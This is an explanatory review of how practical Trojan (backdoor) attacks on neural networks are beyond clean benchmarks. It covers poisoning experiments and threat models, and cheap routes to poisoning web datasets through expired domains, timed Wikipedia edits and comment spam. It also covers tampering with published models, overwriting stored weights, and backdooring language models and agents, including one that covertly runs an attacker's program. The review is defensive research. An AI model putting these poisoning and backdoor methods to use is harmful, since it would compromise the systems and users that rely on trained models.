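# Judging whether neural network Trojan attacks are practical outside controlled datasets

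## Trojan attacks and the laboratory setting in which they are tested

A Trojan attack, also called a backdoor attack, gives a neural network hidden behaviour that stays dormant until an input contains a signal the attacker chose in advance. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do, so a buyer usually checks it by counting its mistakes on test examples. This check misses the attack because the test examples do not contain the attacker's signal.

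A car might use a classifier that takes a photograph of a road sign and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". A backdoored version still returns "stop" for an ordinary stop sign, but returns "speed limit" for a stop sign with a small yellow sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, which is the pattern, object, phrase or condition in an input that activates the hidden behaviour. "Speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a similar case in which a face recognition system identifies anyone wearing one particular pair of sunglasses as the same chosen person.

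A Trojan attacker has to reach the system twice, once before deployment to plant the backdoor and once afterwards to present the trigger. An attacker who uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to exploit errors in an honestly trained network, needs access only to the input.

An attacker can gain this early access in three ways, and *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) links each to an ordinary way that users save effort. A user may download a dataset that the attacker has poisoned. A user may send good data to an outside company for training, and the company may tamper with the training process. Or a user may download a finished model whose weights already contain the backdoor. The attacker has more control, and the user less, with a finished model than with a poisoned dataset. A user can still clean a poisoned dataset, but cannot change a model that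 is available only through an online interface.

### The standard experiment

Most published success rates come from one experimental design. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) standardised it so that 20 attacks and 32 defences could run under the same conditions. The researcher begins with a public dataset, most commonly CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels.

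From here on, the researcher acts as both attacker and victim. As the attacker, the researcher picks some of the training images, usually at random, adds the trigger to each and changes its label to the target label. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that has been altered. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates. As the victim, the researcher then trains a network as usual on the mix of clean and altered images.

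Two measurements follow, both on test images that played no part in training. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them in essentially this form:

Clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

Attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

Here f is the trained network, x is a test image, y is its true label, T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and t is the target label. Pr is a probability over test images, which researchers estimate by counting. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the network labels correctly, and ASR is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. The attacker needs both to be high, since a user would reject a network that failed on ordinary images.

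No special training method is necessary to install the backdoor. Li and colleagues express the attack as the minimisation of a sum. One of its terms penalises poisoned images that a person or a program could spot, and the simplest attacks set that term to zero. Two parts remain:

Loss = (mean of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean examples) + λ × (mean of ℓ(f(T(x)), t) over poisoned examples)

The symbol ℓ is the penalty on a wrong answer, and λ is the weight given to the backdoor relative to the honest task. In the simplest attacks, λ equals the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The sum is then proportional to the average penalty over the whole mixed dataset, which any victim already minimises in training. An attacker who supplies only data can therefore rely on the victim's ordinary training to install the backdoor. At a 5% poisoning rate λ is only about 0.05, but a fixed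 patch is easy to fit, so training can make both terms small at once.

Recent results show that Trojan attacks work well under standard conditions. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten attacks under a common protocol. With a simple patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack success rate was 100%, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 94.5%, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on clean data. The attack success rate was still 100% when only 0.3% of the training images (150) were patched.

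### False labels and correct labels

The experiment above is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker gives the poisoned examples false labels. The training set would contain pictures of stop signs with stickers, labeled "speed limit", and a person who looked through the data could see that the labels were wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels correct and alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, such as speed-limit signs, relying on the network to learn to associate the trigger with that class.

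Clean-label attacks are harder to achieve, because the network can learn the label from the sign itself with little reliance on the trigger. They also limit how much data an attacker can poison. Abad and colleagues point out that in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, poisoning every image of one class affects only 1% of the data. They consider clean-label attacks the more realistic threat and found that defence papers seldom test them.

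Tajalli and colleagues measured both types on four datasets. The figures below are attack success rates, in per cent, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. BadNets is the simple patch attack, and Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks.

| Attack | Labels of poisoned images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | False | 100 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 86.7 |
| Narcissus | Correct | 98.9 | 33.1 | 99.0 | 13.6 |
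| Grond | Correct | 76.6 | 43.5 | 74.3 | 1.8 |

Narcissus looks almost perfect on CIFAR-10 but mostly fails on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes at a somewhat higher resolution. Part of the drop is due to the low poisoning rate, since at a 5% rate its ASR on Imagenette rises to 86.1%. Still, all four datasets are clean public benchmarks, and a reader who saw only the CIFAR-10 results would badly overestimate the attack.

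### BadNets and the claim of practicality

The design goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who wrote in *BadNets* that their case studies demonstrate that backdoor attacks "are practical". They assumed that the attacker is an outside party whom a user pays to train a network. The attacker may change anything about the training, provided that the network has the structure the user ordered and passes the user's accuracy test.

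Their first case study used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues had checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They tried all 90 ways of making one digit pass for another with the single-pixel trigger. The ASR was at least 99.91% in every case, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A variant that made the network classify every digit as the next one succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images. In some runs, training converged only after they adjusted its settings, which a malicious trainer can do but an attacker who only contributes data cannot.

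The second case study, the source of the road-sign example, used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign. Software pasted them onto the images and scaled them to the sign, but could not match the sign's angle. The three backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs.

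The backdoored networks' average clean accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the honest network. However, the bomb backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. The yellow square lowered even the honest network's average accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker itself causes some of the mistakes on triggered images.

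Gu and colleagues tested the trigger once outside the dataset. They put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also retrained a backdoored network on Swedish signs and found that part of the effect persisted. The experiments establish that a dishonest trainer with full control can deliver a network that passes an ordinary accuracy test and misbehaves when the trigger appears, but the evidence that the trigger works on a real street comes from a single sign.

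### What makes the setting ideal

The test datasets are small and clean. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of its ten classes, and nearly all the labels are correct, so few other labelling errors compete with the attacker's false labels. Data from the open web is uneven and contains many errors, which could weaken a backdoor or help hide the poisoned examples. Tests on CIFAR-10 cannot show which of these happens. Abad and colleagues report that over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

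The trigger is also unnaturally stable. Software pastes the same pattern into the training and test images, so printing, lighting, distance and the camera never alter it. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of attacks on object detectors, most backdoor research on image classification has used digital triggers of this kind, which are less effective in real applications because they require editing the image. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* calls small white squares and diffuse noise practically impossible to realise physically. This is too strong for squares, since a Post-it note is one, but it is fair for noise spread over a whole image and for a bright pixel in a fixed corner of the frame, which no sticker on a sign could reliably produce.

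The attacker and victim also share one dataset. The researcher selects the images to poison from the collection the victim will train on, and the test images come from the same source. Someone who plants images on the web for a company to collect sees little of the company's other data. Even with full access, the results depend partly on chance. Wu and colleagues found that results varied widely when they repeated attacks with a new random selection of images, and that the selection method mattered more at a 1% poisoning rate than at 10%.

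Finally, the researcher measures ASR straight after training, before anyone searches the data for odd examples or trains the model further on new data, as a company adapting a downloaded model would. These simplifications make sense in a study of how backdoors form because they remove other causes, but they become a problem when a reader treats the resulting percentage as a forecast of how the attack would perform outside the laboratory.

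### A survey that raises the question

Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* that the attacks they review mainly fool networks in a "laboratory" environment and rely on standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR to prove their effectiveness. In the abstract, they also say they will assess whether such attacks are feasible in real-world scenarios, as opposed to "controlled ideal datasets".

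The survey does not make that assessment. It comes closest in two tables that compare five families of attack, which work through the data, the model, the software libraries, individual neurons or the hardware. One table ranks the families from "lowest" to "highest" in universality and rates each as easy or difficult to carry out and to defend against. Data-based attacks, for example, are rated easy to carry out, difficult to defend against and lowest in universality. The other table lists advantages and disadvantages, such as the weak transferability of data-based attacks between datasets. Jin and colleagues give no measurements for these ratings and describe no deployment against which a reader could check them. They still conclude that attacks are effective in the physical world, but report no test of their own to support this.

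*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) later compared attacks quantitatively in a narrower setting, where several organisations hold different information about the same people and train a model jointly. It tested existing attacks under the same conditions on realistic datasets. The attacks succeeded less often than the original papers had reported, and some reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The paper concludes that a high attack success rate alone does not make an attack practical.

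"Practical" bundles together several claims, and an attack can pass on one and fail on another. To judge a particular result, a reader has to ask:

1. What must the attacker know and control, and would anyone outside the laboratory have that access?
2. How many training examples must the attacker poison, as a number and as a share of the data?
3. Does the reported ASR reflect the backdoor, or would an honest model often give the same output on the same triggered inputs?
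4. Does the attack still work when the attacker cannot see the victim's data and has to prepare it on other data?
5. Does the trigger still work after it has passed through a real scene, a camera and the system's own processing?
6. Does the backdoor survive further training, data filtering and inspection of the model?
7. Has anyone found such attacks in systems that people actually use?

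## What the attacker must know and control

A published success rate was measured for an attacker with particular powers, so it applies to a real system only if someone could have the same powers there. A threat model describes what the attacker knows, wants and can change, and how the defender can respond. A useful one is specific enough to check. For example, an engineer could confirm or deny that "anyone with a free account can upload labelled photographs, and the company retrains on all uploads each month", but "the attacker can poison the training data" is too vague.

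A Trojan attacker needs access to the training data, the training process or the finished weights. Most attacks also require some knowledge of the victim's data, training settings or network architecture (the number, type and arrangement of layers). Dirty-label attacks require control of the labels. Finally, someone has to get the trigger into an input that the deployed model receives.

An attacker may easily meet one of these demands but fail another. A company that trains a network for a customer controls the data, labels and architecture, but its staff may never go near the customer's cameras. Someone who posts pictures on a website may live next door to one of the cameras but know nothing about the network.

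### Reaching the system twice

An attacker must be able to present the trigger to the finished model, a requirement that is easy to leave out. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a paper on defences, assumes an attacker who can change a dataset in any way before releasing it but does not know the victim's architecture. Its description of the attacker's capabilities does not cover how a triggered input would reach the model. This makes no difference in an experiment, but it might determine whether the attack works in a factory, because a stranger who poisoned a public collection of product photographs may have no way to put a marked product in front of the inspection camera.

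*BadReasoner* (2025) describes how an attacker could both plant the backdoor and deliver the trigger. The attacker publishes a backdoored language model on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models, and a developer downloads it and builds an online service on it. The attacker then sends the service queries containing the trigger, as any customer could, to make the model reason at needless length and run up the developer's computing bill. A reader can check each step for a given service by asking where its model came from and whether strangers can query it.

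An attacker can also choose a trigger that innocent people will supply, such as a common phrase or a type of sunglasses. The backdoor then activates at times the attacker did not choose, and each activation could lead someone to notice it. An attacker who wants to open a particular door on a particular day still has to bring the trigger there or send someone with it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Only 6.6% said that a third party could access their training data, while 71.6% said that this was impossible. Only 4.7% reported that a third party could both access the training data and supply inputs to the deployed model.

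This low figure covers only direct access to the final training set. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it earlier. Nearly half of all respondents (48.1%) said they took models from third parties and fine-tuned them (trained them further on their own data). Grosse and colleagues do not report how many of these systems also accept outside queries, but 39.5% of respondents allowed them. If the two answers were unrelated, about 19% of the systems would be open to an attacker who could tamper with the supplied model and later query the system, four times the share open through direct access to data.

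The survey is a rough guide because Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and professional groups, 70 of the 271 respondents skipped some questions, and the answers date from mid-2023. The answers may also miss some ways to attack. For example, the owner of a street camera might truthfully say that outsiders cannot query the model, although anyone can walk past the camera with a sticker. Still, the respondents' practices clearly differ from what much of the research assumes. Of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their sample, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few respondents drew that share of their data from public sources; most used either a great deal of public data or none.

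### Contributing data and taking over web pages

The easiest way for an attacker to get data into a training set is to contribute it openly. In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) argue that an attacker could realistically enter a database that collects examples from many users just by contributing to it. This takes little more than the time to prepare the examples, and contributors often supply the labels too. The obvious evidence to look for is a sign-up page and a statement that the company trains on what users send.

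Many large datasets have no contributors in this sense, because their makers collect them from the web. Researchers long assumed, without asking how, that an attacker could get material into such a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how this could be done in ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. Each dataset is a list of web addresses, so anyone who trains on it has to download the images. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who trains on it see different images.

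To estimate the cost, they checked which lapsed domains in the ten lists were for sale. They calculated that $1,000 would buy control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A table in the revised paper, which adds three newer datasets, gives minimum figures of 0.01% to 0.61%. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or roughly 40,000 images. Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of the images in another list, COYO-700M, for less than $1,000 even on the day it came out.

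Controlling these images helps an attacker only if people still download them. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six domains from each dataset and recorded incoming requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

This attacker cannot control the labels, because the captions are fixed in the list, but can buy domains whose images already have suitable captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether that is enough by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel one chosen picture in 60% of cases. A second test, meant to make an image filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both tests targeted a particular picture, which the attacker would have to know in advance, and neither used a trigger. The study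 is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can cheaply change images in web datasets, but it does not measure how well a Trojan attack using those images would work.

Editing Wikipedia is free. Developers train models on copies that Wikipedia releases twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach an article and make a malicious edit just before. The copy keeps the edit even if a moderator undoes it minutes later. From past records of edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%. They made no edits themselves, and they say limits on editing and bans on suspicious users would keep a real attacker below these figures.

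Maintainers have since added some protection. By the paper's last revision, six of the ten datasets came with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each image file that no longer match if the file changes. The three newer datasets in the revised table had none. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. The check rejects replaced images, but also harmless ones that a website has resized or compressed. For Conceptual Captions 3M, one of the ten datasets, 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots, but the paper records no change to the procedure.

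An attacker does not even need to own a page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied someone who posts comments on other people's websites using automated tools. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would end up in the training data of a language model by multiplying three shares:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

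The first number is the share of pages with a comment section, in a sample of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many language models train. The second is the share of comments that remain after software extracts the text from the page, and the third is the share of those pages that pass the developer's filters. Earlier work estimated that a backdoor in a language model needs about 250 documents. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place that many. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300.

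Graf and colleagues simulated the comments rather than posting them on live sites, so spam filters and moderators could push these numbers up. They also used only one developer's filters. Their method can still rule out some routes. When they applied it to online advertisements, they found that the pages saved by Common Crawl don't contain the advertiser's text, so buying advertisements would poison nothing. As with the image datasets, the evidence concerns access to training data. The models they trained on poisoned text learned to prefer one brand to another, without any trigger.

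### Supplying or training the model

An attacker who publishes a model chooses the data, labels, architecture and training method, and doesn't need to know anything about the victim. The attacker must train a model or alter an existing one, and then get someone to use it, which is harder.

Plenty of evidence shows that people use models from strangers. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a US intelligence community research programme to find backdoors in models. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of how they were trained. The report also mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers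 offered a tampered model under a name easily mistaken for a legitimate one. Few developers would choose a model from an unknown publisher, and the misleading name gets around that problem.

A developer may also depend on a publisher without knowing it. Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from other models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures model use, traces these adaptations through a tag that records the parent model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites research showing that such dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked. Someone checking a threat model should therefore ask about every earlier model the network was adapted from, as well as who published it.

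The hired trainer in the *BadNets* experiments has the same control over training and a guaranteed customer. A firm that deliberately sold backdoored networks would risk its business, but an employee might act without the firm's consent. Reese and colleagues point out that insiders already have legitimate access. They cite a press report that an intern at the technology company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model by changing its code. The report does not describe a Trojan attack, but if it is accurate, the intern had the access needed for one.

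### Altering a model after training

The attacker can also wait until the model is finished and then change its stored weights. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) argues that this stage deserves more attention than it gets. Experts usually train models in well-guarded settings, but finished models often run on the devices of ordinary users, who can be tricked into running a malicious program.

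Earlier attacks of this kind needed the victim's exact weights and a long calculation on the victim's device to choose which weights to change. Qi and colleagues removed both requirements. Their attacker needs only the architecture and a few unlabelled images similar to those the model handles. The attacker overwrites a narrow part of the victim's model with a very small network, prepared in advance, that reacts to the trigger. Large networks have spare capacity, so the rest of the model works almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy fell by only 0.02%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the attack success rate was above 99% and clean accuracy fell by less than 1%.

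These figures come from experiments in which Qi and colleagues changed the weights directly with a script. They also tested physical triggers and showed in the laboratory how existing hacking tools could make the change. This makes the attack more credible than one that requires access to the victim's training, but the attacker must be able to write to the model file or the device's memory. A program that compared the file with the original before loading it would detect a change to the file.

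Models on company servers are also exposed. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz found misconfigurations in the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, the misconfigurations gave the researchers access to private models, and Reese and colleagues say an attacker with such access could begin to modify what was stored there. A skilled intruder or an employee could have this access, but a member of the public could not.

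### Are the usual assumptions too generous?

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, argue that many threat models do not represent what attackers face in practice. Some papers let the attacker control almost the entire training set, which they say makes success hardly surprising. Others design an attack around particular test inputs and evaluate it on the same ones, although a real attacker could not know exactly what a camera will record. These examples come from poisoning attacks without triggers, so they are only indirect evidence against Trojan attacks. They also make the familiar criticism that most papers on Trojan attacks use triggers that reach the model almost unaltered.

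Dawson and colleagues go further, arguing that customers rarely outsource training, that a provider caught planting backdoors would never recover its reputation, and that a company whose training process was open to an attacker would already have suffered a catastrophic security failure. They give no figures for how rare outsourcing is. They also object that researchers assume a helpless defender who receives data and has no say in how it was collected.

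Their experiment shows that the attack depends heavily on this last assumption. They supposed that the defender knows which contributor sent each example, and trained a separate network on each contributor's labelled data. Each network also learned from the other contributors' images, without their labels, and the networks voted on every new image. A malicious contributor could corrupt only one vote. On CIFAR-10 images with triggers, the vote was 93.4% accurate, compared with 12.3% for a single network trained normally on all the data. On German traffic signs with triggers, it was 97.6% accurate, compared with 0.5%. The defence would be weaker against one person with many accounts, and it is hard to apply to data collected from the web.

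The objection to outsourced training is weaker now that developers rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Abad and colleagues describe attackers who release a backdoored model of their own. Such attackers do not need to be hired, and those who upload a model under an invented name have no reputation to lose. The assumption that the attacker knows the victim's data is also sound in some cases. Graf and colleagues note that the makers of several open language models publish both their data sources and their filtering tools.

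A defender can seldom be sure how much an attacker knows, which is also a general argument for worst-case assumptions. A defence that stops a fully informed attacker should also stop one with the same tools but less information. Cinà and colleagues accept this argument and say that assuming complete knowledge is particularly helpful for evaluating defences.

An attack that succeeds with full control of training may fail for someone who can only post comments, so its success rate is at best an upper limit for the weaker attacker. If it fails even with every advantage, a reader can set it aside. Papers that propose defences therefore have good reason to assume a powerful attacker, but a paper that calls an attack practical has to name someone who could have the powers it assumes. It should also explain why that person would carry out the attack, because attackers weigh costs against benefits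 just as defenders do, as Grosse and colleagues note.

### A completed threat model

The attack by Qi and colleagues is a good example because they state most of its requirements. Suppose the target is a home security camera that sends pictures to the owner's computer, where a classifier decides whether the person at the door belongs to the family. The middle column below lists what the attack needs, and the right-hand column lists what someone would have to find out about this system.

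| Part of the threat model | What the attack needs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pictures with the trigger receive the attacker's label, and other pictures keep their usual labels | Whether the label "family member" opens the door or only silences an alarm |
| Access | Permission to overwrite part of the stored model | Whether an ordinary program on the computer can write to the model file |
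| Knowledge | The architecture and a few similar images, but not the weights | Whether the maker uses a published architecture, and the same one in every unit |
| Control of labels | None | Nothing |
| Presenting the trigger | A physical object in view of the camera | Whether the attacker can find the house and stand at the door |
| Defender | The altered file stays in use | Whether the software verifies the file, and how often updates replace it |

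An attacker could plausibly get the necessary access and knowledge, since people do run malicious programs by mistake and many products share an architecture. Combining these with the trigger is harder. A self-spreading program might infect thousands of computers, but its author would have to travel to one of the houses to benefit. A burglar who has already picked a house would have to infect the computer in that particular house. Anyone who can rewrite files on that computer could probably switch off the alarm instead, so the backdoor is worth the effort only if the camera must appear to work normally until the burglar arrives.

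## How much training data must be poisoned

An attacker who can add data to a training set must still add enough for the attack to work. Papers usually state the amount as a poisoning rate, which means little until a reader converts it into a number of examples and then into the effort needed to place them. One per cent of a 50,000-image dataset such as CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which a single contributor could upload. In a corpus of a billion documents, the same rate is ten million documents. If the attacker posts them as web comments and 0.13% of attempts reach the corpus, as Graf and colleagues estimated, this would take about 7.7 billion attempts.

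Poisoning rates can also mislead readers comparing two attacks. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that blends a faint pattern into whole images, poisoning 0.10% of Tiny ImageNet and 1.00% of Imagenette. The second rate is ten times the first, but the numbers of poisoned images are almost equal, at 100 and 94.

### The 250-document result

The best-known evidence for counting poisoned examples, rather than measuring their share of the training data, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* examines whether a larger training set protects a language model by diluting the poison during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Earlier work assumed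 that an attacker controls a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models look harder to attack because they train on more text, so the attacker needs more poisoned text.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice as much text, which separates the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

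Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short made-up marker as the trigger, then random tokens. The payload, the behaviour that the trigger sets off, was gibberish. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as one picked from 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was then noticeably degraded.

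The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The effect was about the same in both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. Because perplexity is an average, these figures do not show the share of prompts on which the attack worked.

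Souly and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that did measure the attack success rate, using a different payload, a switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Perhaps the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. When whole batches were poisoned, the attack needed about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples. The figure of 250 examples is therefore specific to one payload and one way of distributing the poisoned examples.

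Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, this time with a harmful payload. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The size of the dataset, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made little difference. They fitted this curve to the results:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 86%. By this formula, reaching an ASR of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the curve is unreliable outside the range they tested.

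The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. Researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the smallest dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

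The pretraining results cover only simple payloads. Gibberish could make a service useless to some people, but it does not steal data or run a program. The harmful payload was used only in fine-tuning, where the attacker needs access to a smaller and usually better-guarded dataset. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training set. An attacker would have to publish many more, because a developer's data selection would discard most of them. The backdoor would then have to survive later safety training.

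Summaries tend to omit these limits. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, lists as a key finding that whether poisoning succeeds depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. Experiments from 2026 support this in some settings and contradict it in others.

### Replications and challenges

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a partial replication with a different goal: making a fine-tuned model reveal its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the share of data extracted almost word for word stayed between 6.48% and 7.51% for one model and between 5.96% and 6.34% for another as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. Souly and colleagues covered a much wider range of dataset sizes.

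Graf and colleagues reported their figures as rates, but these show the same pattern. They trained models of different sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same rate means 20 times as many poisoned tokens for their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) as for their smallest (65 million). A rate of 0.01% gave the smallest model about 260,000 poisoned tokens and raised its preference for the promoted brand by 9.5 percentage points. A rate of 0.001% gave the largest model about 520,000 and raised its preference by 11.2 points. With ten times as many poisoned tokens, the increases were 18.6 points for the smallest model and 18.7 for the largest. The number of poisoned tokens predicts these effects far better than the rate, but the poison had no trigger, so the results are only indirect evidence about Trojan attacks.

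A more harmful payload seems to need far more than 250 documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained each model further on clean data. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

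For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. With the file-path trigger, the rate was lower for smaller models, at 13.1% for 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% for 1.7 billion, although all three models had trained on the same amounts of text and poisoned data.

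Hu and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate, using the rare-string trigger and one training run at each rate. The ASR fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even the lowest rate meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the earlier study. The two studies differ in payload, later training and measure of success, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. They also did not test the much stronger file-path trigger at these low rates. Still, we cannot assume that 250 documents would be enough for a different payload.

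In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the poison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on lists of numbers. A copy of the model told to answer in German wrote the poisoned lists for a user called Michael. These lists contained no German words, but they carried statistical traces of the model that wrote them. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers combined the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Without clean lists, the rate was at most 4.0%, even with 20 times as many poisoned lists.

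Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can attribute the German to the task. Clean lists show the same task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

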